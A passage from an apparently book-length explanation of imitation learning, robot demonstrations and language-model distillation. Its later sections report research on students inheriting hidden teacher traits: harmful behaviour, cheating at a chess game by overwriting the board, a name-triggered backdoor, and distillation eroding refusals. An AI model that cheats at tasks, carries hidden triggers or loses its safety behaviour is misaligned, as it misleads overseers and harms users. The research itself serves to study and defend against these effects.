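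In *RDGen*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in simulation to pick up an object and put it in a box, then ran it on a real arm to record demonstrations for a general model. Recording this way still requires a robot, but not an operator. The agent placed a cube successfully in all 20 of its recorded runs, and its movements were smoother than an operator's, with less than a fifth of the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A model trained on these demonstrations placed the cube in 8 of 10 trials and a cola bottle in all 10, compared with 6 and 7 for a model trained on teleoperation. There were too few trials to rule out chance, but an advantage is plausible because smooth, consistent movements are easier to predict.

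### Whether human data is a ceiling

The best-known argument for training without human demonstrations comes from Go. DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo learned to predict moves from some 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day of training.

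AlphaGo Zero learned by imitating its own search instead of human players. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, and its network was then trained to predict the moves the search favoured, using the same kind of loss as behavioural cloning. A better network made the next search stronger, so the demonstrations improved as the network did.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply this lesson to AI in general. (Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.) They accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently, but think it unlikely to go beyond human level on its own. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, systems are running out of things to learn from human data, so agents would have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver has since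 founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, the company uses no human data in training.

The usual reply is that trial and error needs a competent start. Suppose hammering has three stages and a hand moving at random gets through each 1% of the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, which takes 23 days of continuous practice at two seconds each. A clone that gets through the first two stages half the time, and the third still 1% of the time, needs about 200 attempts, or under seven minutes. Go is unusual because even two players moving at random finish a game and one of them wins. It also has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly.

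AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, fits the reply better than it fits the original argument. According to Silverton Consulting's *Super human intelligence*, it started from proofs written by people and then generated far more of its own.

But some physical tasks can be learned without demonstrations. *nanoG1*, an individual developer's project, taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 59 seconds on a single graphics processor, with no demonstrations or recordings of human movement. Walking is a favourable case because the reward can be based on how closely the robot's speed matches the requested speed at every step, so even clumsy attempts get useful feedback. The developer spent six days tuning the simulator and the training method to bring the time down from six hours. Commercial developers may still use human data for this kind of task. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that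 really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that Figure trained its balance controller on over 1,000 hours of human movement as well as in 200,000 parallel simulations.

The two positions are compatible if demonstrations are only the first stage of training. Pure cloning has no measure of success, so it can't identify which departures from the expert are improvements. A reward provides that measure. *FetchMan*, whose scripted demonstrations stopped helping after 50,000, went on to use reinforcement learning in simulation. Techno-Science's *This robot learned in 150,000 virtual worlds before acting for real* reports that the resulting policy reached and grasped an object in 73.3% of trials on a physical humanoid, with no further training. The earlier plateau of 67% was measured in simulation, so the two figures don't show how much reinforcement learning added.

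### Language models at the controls

General language models can now operate robots with little or no robot training, so they might also provide demonstrations. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs on each of ten tasks and could save notes for the scored attempts, in which the rooms were changed.

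Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It completed every piano, abacus and conveyor task, and all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. The models were far worse at grasping. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

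These models would therefore make poor demonstrators for the handling tasks that most need data. They are also slow and expensive. In a separate test that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical arms. With improved control software it succeeded in all ten attempts, but a typical attempt took four minutes, and AI processing cost an average of $12.72 per attempt, compared with $164 with the original software. In the earlier budget for 1,600 demonstrations, the operators' pay for recording came to about a dollar per demonstration, though for a shorter task.

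Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. For now, they seem more useful for preparing demonstrations than for performing them. *DREAM* already uses a language model to write its goals, and *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, from Understanding Robots, predicts that engineers will use Astra to generate simulated scenes and training data.

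### The habits of a machine expert

A trained agent learns whatever behavior earns reward, and its student copies that behavior. Rajeswaran and colleagues' shaped rewards produced agents that held the hammer strangely and unlatched the door with an odd wrist movement. An agent trained to move one particular ball also performed poorly when the ball's size or weight changed. Agents that had started from human demonstrations moved more naturally and handled such changes better, presumably because people have sensible habits that the reward left out.

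Even a well-designed reward can teach an agent a habit that causes trouble later. Zhu and colleagues' reward penalises any departure from a straight line between the start and the target, which helps explain why the movements are so smooth. This is harmless on an empty table, but a model that learns only from such recordings gets no examples of reaching around an obstacle such as a jug. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that the method extends easily to folding clothes or tightening screws, where a good reward is much harder to write.

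Errors in the simulator are passed on in the same way. Zhu and colleagues found one in how rotations are represented as numbers. Two sets of numbers, one the negative of the other, can represent the same orientation, and the real robot's software could switch between them at random, so one pose would have looked like two different situations to the agent. They fixed this by always supplying both sets in a consistent order. They also added random position errors of 5 millimetres during training so that the agent would not depend on perfect measurements.

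A simulator can also be wrong about how people behave. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a simulation in which Fetch Robotics assumed that warehouse workers would always walk to the nearest robot. They didn't, which greatly affected how well the company's algorithms worked. An expert trained in that simulation would have learned to wait for workers who had gone elsewhere, and students trained on its demonstrations would have learned to do the same.

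Keeping only the successful runs does not catch such errors, because the simulator that contains the error is also used to judge success. Sato and colleagues checked their reconstruction by testing the same policies in simulation and on the robot. Success rates were usually 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation than on the robot, but the ranking of the policies was correct on both tasks. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because there were only three kinds of policy to rank.

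Some gaps appear only when the robot goes somewhere new. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on an unusually rough, high-friction carpet, so the engineers bought a lot of carpets.

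## Training a language model on another model's outputs

A language model can produce demonstrations for another model without a robot or a simulator, as long as someone supplies the questions. Unlike a human writer, it can also compute how likely it would have been to write each word of someone else's answer. Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, therefore comes in two forms. In offline distillation, the student copies answers that the teacher wrote, while in on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them.

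### Copying the teacher's answers

Offline distillation is behavioural cloning in which the expert is another model. Developers collect questions, sample several answers to each from the teacher model, discard the bad answers and fine-tune the student model on the rest.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives an example of the filtering. To start training its largest models, the Qwen team first dropped problems that had no checkable answer or that another model could solve without reasoning. It then had an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B (with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network), write several solutions to each remaining problem. Finally, it dropped solutions that were wrong or that repeated themselves, guessed, switched language partway or contradicted their own summaries. This kind of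 filter catches a wrong result more easily than a wrong step that happens to lead to the right result.

This procedure needs only text from the teacher, and a team can reuse one set of answers to train many students. Its weakness, as usual with cloning, is that the student gets no practice at continuing its own text.

### Scoring the student's answers

On-policy distillation works like this:

1. The student writes an answer to a question.
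2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, the probability it would have given that token after the same preceding text. It writes nothing itself, so this takes a single pass.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

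Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows a teacher model's token-by-token scores for one wrong answer from a student model. The question was about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer was zero because they melt. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave bad scores to the tokens that began each wrong line of reasoning, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning would have indicated only that the whole answer was wrong.

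As in DAgger, the teacher judges situations the student reached on its own. A teacher model does this far faster than a person because it can score thousands of tokens at once. It can also score unfinished answers, so training can use short or partial attempts.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which has two directions. If T(x) is the teacher's probability for the next token x and S(x) is the student's, they are

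$$\text{forward: } \sum_x T(x)\ln\frac{T(x)}{S(x)} \qquad\quad \text{reverse: } \sum_x S(x)\ln\frac{S(x)}{T(x)}$$

Forward KL averages over the tokens the teacher would generate and grows when the student gives them low probability. Reverse KL swaps the two models, averaging over the student's tokens and growing when the teacher gives them low probability. Both are zero when the models' probabilities match exactly.

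Take the earlier answer about descaling a kettle, and suppose that only two tokens could follow "Fill it with water and". The teacher gives "vinegar" 0.9 and "soap" 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. Then

$$\text{forward} = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

Reverse KL is larger here because the student often writes "soap" and the teacher rarely does. If the two models swapped probabilities, the two KL values would swap too. Forward KL would then be larger, because the student would rarely write a word that the teacher writes half the time.

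Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises forward KL. On-policy distillation normally uses reverse KL, because the student's own tokens provide an estimate of it. In the example, a student that writes "soap" gets a penalty of ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, and one that writes "vinegar" gets a bonus of 0.59. The average penalty is 0.51, which is the reverse KL.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher. Forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, so it can assign probability to text the teacher would rarely produce. Reverse KL lets the student settle on one of the teacher's ways of answering, but it can't teach a token that the student never writes, because that token never gets a score.

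For this reason, developers often use both procedures, the offline one first. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a typical schedule for training a 4B student with a 30B teacher. The student first learned from 20,000 of the teacher's solutions, with forward KL as part of the loss. It then generated four answers to each of 50,000 other prompts, and the teacher scored them with reverse KL.

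### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

*Qwen3 Technical Report* contains the best-known cost comparison, between two ways of further training a small model that had already been through offline distillation. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME'24 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
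| None | not reported | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on both tests and took a tenth of the time. But it requires a teacher that has already been trained, and the Qwen team had used reinforcement learning in training its large models.

Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with more offline training. Its 8B student scored 60% on AIME'24 after learning from answers to 400,000 prompts, and extrapolating from the training curve suggested that 70% would take about 2 million. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By the company's count, this took 9 times less computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and 30 times less if the teacher still had to generate them.

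These ratios cover only the improvement from 60% to 70%. The computation listed for 2 million prompts is four times that for the first 400,000, so it seems to include only the other 1.6 million. If we include the first stage on both sides of the comparison, reaching 70% takes about 3.4 to 4.4 times less computation in total, though this estimate still depends on an extrapolated curve.

A much less favourable result came in November 2026 from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to a question and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. If the student has N_s parameters and the teacher N_t, the arithmetic operations needed per token are about

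$$\text{GRPO: } 10N_s \qquad\quad \text{on-policy distillation: } 10N_s + 2N_t$$

The student uses 2N_s FLOPs to generate each token, 2N_s to recompute its probability and 6N_s for the update. With a 1.7B student and a 32B teacher, distillation takes 4.8 times as much compute per token as GRPO, so the student has to learn that much more from each token for distillation to be as compute-efficient.

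With ready-made Qwen3 models as teachers, GRPO generally reached higher accuracy than distillation for the same computation. On programming problems, GRPO reached 46.4% after 0.6 EFLOP (an EFLOP is a billion billion operations). Distillation from an 8B teacher peaked at 36.7% after 45.7 EFLOP, and from a 32B teacher at 28.7%. GRPO did better even on mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher usually solved, where GRPO should have had almost no successes to learn from. Students of these teachers also wrote longer and longer answers until they hit the length limit, so every training step took more computation.

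Operation counts overstate how much time a large teacher adds to training, because a GPU can score all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel but has to generate them one by one. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4B teacher and 1,043 seconds, only 20% longer, with three scoring models, one of them 8B. For someone who pays by the hour, a large teacher therefore adds less to the bill than its operation count implies, but cheaper scoring would not have closed the ten-point gap on programming.

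It isn't clear why these results differ so much from Qwen's. The Qwen student had already learned offline from its teachers, which should have made its answers resemble theirs. But Liu and colleagues also used QwQ-32B to teach students that had trained offline on its answers, and GRPO still worked better. Outside teachers worked better than GRPO only when the student wrote one answer per question instead of eight, and only on mathematics.

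Distillation often looks better in papers that count training steps instead of computation. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a modified form of distillation took a 1.7B student from 10% to over 41% on AIME'24 in 150 updates, by which point GRPO had reached about 25%. Ordinary distillation was less reliable. On a set of logic puzzles, the student improved at first, but its performance collapsed halfway through training and never matched its teacher's.

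### Teachers that started as the student

Distillation takes far less compute when the teacher is a further-trained copy of the student. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4B model on mathematics until it scored 33.9%, which took 10.1 EFLOP. They then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher after 1.6 EFLOP. When it wrote one answer per question, it needed 0.2 EFLOP, a fiftieth of what GRPO used. A year earlier, Thinking Machines had found a similar reduction of 50 to 100 times. Its explanation is that most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, while distillation only has to learn the strategy that the search found.

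Copying a trained model saves no computation on its own, because that model has to be trained first. It becomes useful when there are several teachers with different specialties. Liu and colleagues trained one specialist in mathematics and one in programming, which took 10.7 EFLOP in total. They then distilled both into a single student, sending each question to the specialist in its subject, which took another 0.55 EFLOP. The student matched a model trained by GRPO on both subjects at once, and the whole process, including training the specialists, used 42% less computation. With four subjects, the saving was about 32%. Using a single outside teacher worked badly with two subjects, and with four the student ended at 0%. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese open models, also use distillation to merge specialists.

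An earlier version of a model can also help it recover lost skills. Thinking Machines trained an 8B assistant on internal company documents mixed with ordinary chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. After further training with the original assistant as its teacher, its instruction score recovered to 83% and its knowledge score rose to 41%.

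This kind of training doesn't need a large computing cluster. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports a trial on one machine with eight GPUs, where a student model learned its teacher's shorter style of reasoning without losing performance. The trial used no reward for solving tasks.

### DAgger for software agents

An agent that repairs software has to search files, edit code and run tests over many turns, and one early mistake can ruin the rest. A weak student working alone often goes wrong within a few turns, so a teacher that scores the remaining turns is mostly scoring a hopeless attempt. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (May 2026), Li, Qiang and colleagues let the teacher take some of the turns.

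On each turn, either the teacher or the student acts, chosen at random. The probability of choosing the teacher starts high and falls as training goes on. Whichever model acts, the teacher labels the turn with the action it would take, and the student trains on those labels with the ordinary log loss. In a second version, the student acts alone for a while, and the teacher then completes the task.

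The students were Qwen3 models with 4B and 8B parameters, and the teacher was a 30B Qwen3 model specialised in programming. The students trained on 2,338 real software faults from the SWE-Gym collection. They were evaluated on 100 other faults from that collection and 466 from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. A repair counts as successful if the software then passes its tests.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym (%) | 4B, SWE-bench (%) | 8B, SWE-Gym (%) | 8B, SWE-bench (%) |
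|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 11.2 | 2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 8 | 11.6 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Offline distillation | 15 | 22.9 | 12 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 16 | 23.4 | 16 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16 | 24.5 | 17 | 27.3 |
| DAgger with mixed turns | 17 | 27.3 | 19 | 29.8 |

GRPO was trained on only 293 of the faults, so its row allows only a weak comparison with the others. On SWE-bench, DAgger beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger. With 466 tasks, either lead alone could be due to chance, but a lead with both students makes that less likely.

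The advantage was clearest early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the 4B student trained with DAgger solved 20% of a 100-task portion of SWE-bench, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues also measured the reverse KL between student and teacher on the student's own attempts. Under offline training, it fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13, which is consistent with the student drifting into situations the teacher's recordings didn't cover. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

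### When the teacher makes mistakes

The success of live scoring is puzzling, because Foster and colleagues proved that no method can beat log-loss cloning in general when the demonstrations are clean and the student can represent the expert. Part of the explanation is that some students are too small to match their teacher. But live scoring also beats cloning when the student and teacher have the same design. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the demonstrations in such cases are not clean.

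In their model, the teacher follows an ideal policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise takes an action from some distribution of errors. The student has to match the ideal policy. For a student that learns offline from n recordings, the squared Hellinger distance between its runs and the ideal ones is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$(1+\eta\kappa)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

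As in the clean theorem, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. The new quantity κ is large if errors often produce actions that the policies rarely take. It is 1 if the policies always do the same thing in the same state.

With no errors, the horizon H drops out of the formula, as in the clean case. With an error rate of 5%, the middle factor is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and 32,000 for one of 200. Keeping the same guarantee for 200 steps instead of 100 therefore requires roughly 170 times as many recordings. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every offline method needs a number of recordings that grows like (1−η)^(−(H+1)).

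Their worst case shows why. Two candidate policies differ only at the last step, and any earlier error leads to a dead end where both behave alike. At an error rate of 5%, only about one recording in 160 reaches the last step of a 100-step task, and for a 200-step task, only about one in 27,000 does. The other recordings don't show which policy is right. A student that acts for itself reaches the last step every time, and the teacher's advice there is right at least 95% of the time, so asking the teacher a few times is enough to identify the right policy.

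How much the online student gains depends on the ideal policy. If that policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the errors are spread over many actions, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the horizon, and a 5% error rate raises it by only about a tenth. In general, the online requirement grows with the square of the horizon. Ignoring constants, and as multiples of the same quantity, the general bounds are about 3,500 offline and 11,000 online at 100 steps, and about 600,000 offline and 44,000 online at 200 steps. So the theory favours live scoring on long tasks, but not necessarily on short ones.

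Sriraman and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, a small network had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7), writing down the running total each time. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of replacing each total with a random digit, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. Only 0.3% of its recordings were free of errors. A network trained offline on these recordings learned nothing, even after a million examples.

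Ordinary on-policy distillation failed as well. The student's answers included some randomly chosen tokens, and once one of these was wrong, the teacher's feedback on the rest was random too. The method that worked, NAIL, makes the student write its most likely token at every step while collecting feedback, and it reached perfect accuracy. With a clean teacher, offline training learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

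The second task was GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student that scored 9% before training. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which made it choose unlikely tokens more often and cut its score from 60% to zero. With this noisy teacher, offline training and ordinary on-policy distillation reduced the student's score to zero too, but NAIL with reverse KL raised it above 9%.

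With the normal teacher, every online method beat offline training, and the best reached about 40%, which probably has more to do with the student's size than with noise. Online training took about 24 hours per run, compared with 3 hours offline, though the researchers attribute most of the difference to their simple software and hardware.

Both noisy teachers were extreme cases, and nobody would deliberately train on a model that gets every answer wrong. The tests support the theoretical concern about long recordings that contain errors. But ordinary on-policy distillation failed with both teachers, so the tests don't show that it works with a noisy one.

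### What each method needs from the teacher and the student

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. A team that runs an open model itself can always compute them, but companies that sell access to closed models usually return only text. Text is enough for offline distillation and for DAgger, where the teacher writes what it would have done next. Having access to a teacher's outputs does not mean that its owner permits training on them.

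The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens. If the student writes "vinegar" as one token and the teacher splits it into "vine" and "gar", their probabilities don't line up one to one. This is one reason the teacher and student often come from the same model family. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists methods that try to get around both obstacles, including one for mismatched tokens and another for teachers that provide only text.

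Even with full access, a higher-scoring teacher is not always a better one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* gives two conditions for success: the teacher and student should have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. Researchers can quickly check the first condition by comparing the 16 tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability at every point in the student's answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the student generally came closer to the teacher's score when these lists overlapped more at the start, though they tested this with only one student model.

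Finally, the student's attempts have to be good enough to be worth scoring. A student that fails almost every task within a few turns should first be trained to copy some of the teacher's complete answers. If the student is an agent, the teacher can instead take most of the early turns.

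## What a student picks up from a machine teacher

On-policy distillation works best when the teacher started out as a copy of the student. But this similarity lets the student pick up traits that nobody meant to teach, even when the training data show no sign of them. A student can also fail to learn things its developers wanted it to, such as the knowledge behind a fluent answer or the habit of refusing dangerous requests.

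### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. In its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation), tell a language model that it loves owls.
2. Have this teacher continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
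4. Ask this student to name its favourite animal.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's account of the study, *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. Students also picked up harmful traits from badly behaved teachers, encouraging crime and violence even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the training data.

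The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce this difference, its weights move by $\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta$, where η is the step size. Its movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

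$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J_x^\top J_x\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether x is about owls or numbers. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because its $J_x$ is different.

The theorem is about changed weights, but in the owl experiment only the prompt changed. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A prompt about loving cats shifts the model's internal activity by a roughly constant amount, which they call a steering vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. They could also predict which of 16 animal preferences would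 pass to a student. Four of the preferences had vectors that had no effect when added directly to the model, and none of those four reached a student. The same preference corresponds to a different vector in another model, which would explain why preferences rarely pass between different models.

### Precautions that make it worse

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) suggested that the effect might be a quirk of one training method. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all of a student's weights, and appeared only with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix.

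Feng, Springer and colleagues corrected part of this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), after tuning the learning rate separately for each size of add-on. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when it was trained with the smallest possible add-on. The effect was also stronger with penalties that keep a student close to its starting point and with more distinct examples. Training all the weights can pass on the trait too, but it needs orders of magnitude more data.

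This is awkward because small add-ons, penalties and large datasets are all standard ways to stop training from changing a model more than intended.

Filtering doesn't reliably help either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's preferences pass to a student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 when the text contradicted the preference.

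### Skills and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students also pick up several traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for owls. One teacher cheated at a computer chess game that players could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers altered in random directions tried to cheat in at most 7.3%, so training on an altered teacher's numbers is not enough to explain the increase.

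Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, also trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names or no names. A behavior that appears only in response to a trigger is called a backdoor, and ordinary testing can easily miss it.

Useful skills also passed from teacher to student. A teacher model that was good at counting letters wrote 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

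In the hardest test, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for each word, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the values, compared with 92% for the teacher's. Distillation that uses probabilities may therefore need closer inspection than distillation that uses only text.

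### Style without ability

Early attempts to copy commercial models mostly reproduced their style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies did no better than they had before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and the raters had neither the time nor the expertise to notice.

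Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than copying it broadly. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad copying would need either far more data or a better model to start from.

Later students started from better models and learned from teachers that write out their reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists two models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. The one trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while the one trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 72.6%. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), another 32-billion-parameter model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview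 on competition mathematics by up to 27% after training on just a thousand worked solutions.

As with the assistant fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, pretraining had probably supplied most of the knowledge, and the model learned from the solutions how to work at length and check its steps. This fits the 2023 conclusion better than it first appears, because both results depended mainly on the base model. As in 2023, the practical lesson is to judge a copy by tests with known answers, not by how well it writes.

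### Whether refusals survive

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and distillation can weaken this even when the teacher is well behaved and the data are harmless. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled three small models from larger ones of the same families, using an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They formatted the training text either as a chat, with the special markers that separate the speakers, or as plain text. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded, on the test where each model got worse by the most:

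| Student and test | Before | After, chat format | After, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

The plain format did less damage but also improved the students' ordinary answers less. The teacher doesn't seem to be the main cause of the damage, because fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, did about as much harm to Gemma and Qwen on these tests, though less to Llama. Apparently, any further training that doesn't include refusals can make a model less likely to refuse.

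A compromised teacher adds to the damage. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals to varying degrees, then trained students on their answers to harmless prompts only. The weakest Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful requests, and its student to 60. For the intact teacher and its student, the figures were 4 and 6. The student therefore absorbed

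$$\frac{60-6}{92-4} \approx 0.61$$

of the teacher's deterioration. Llama-2 students held out longer. When their teacher failed on 45 requests, the student failed on only 5, but when the teacher failed on 94, the student failed on 25. König and colleagues did not try altering the teachers in random directions, so part of the loss might come from any disturbance to a teacher.

Studies of reasoning models found milder and more mixed effects. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were about two percentage points worse than their base models at recognising risky content, and extra safety training more than made up for the loss. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation left toxic language about the same and reduced leaks of private information, but raised the rate of stereotyping on harmless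 prompts from 4.9% to 10.5%.

The obvious remedy of distilling refusals too can make students easier to misuse, as happened to three students described in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). Training on simple refusals alone made two of the three safer than they were at the start, though all three still lost some reasoning ability. With reasoning teachers, the problem may be in the reasoning the student copies. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found risky patterns of thought, such as a lack of safety awareness, in the reasoning behind DeepSeek-R1's safe answers. Removing every affected example would have left 6.6% of the data.

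However, a student does not necessarily copy a cautious teacher's faults. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student learned the safety behaviour without refusing harmless requests.

### Leaving suppressed knowledge behind

Developers sometimes want the student not to learn one of the teacher's abilities. *Unlearning* methods train a model to stop showing a dangerous ability, but the ability usually remains in the weights, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a student trained from random weights on such a model's outputs picks up little of the ability.

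In one experiment, researchers taught a small model English and Korean, suppressed its Korean, and then trained a student model only on its outputs. When they tried to teach both models Korean, the suppressed model recovered it quickly. The student took much longer, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never encountered Korean.

The random start was essential. Another student began with the weights of the bilingual model and learned to match the outputs of a model that could not use Korean. It matched them so closely that a test of its behaviour would have found nothing wrong, yet it relearned Korean quickly. Shared weights seem to matter for hidden abilities as they do for hidden preferences.

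Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights partway and repairing them by distillation:

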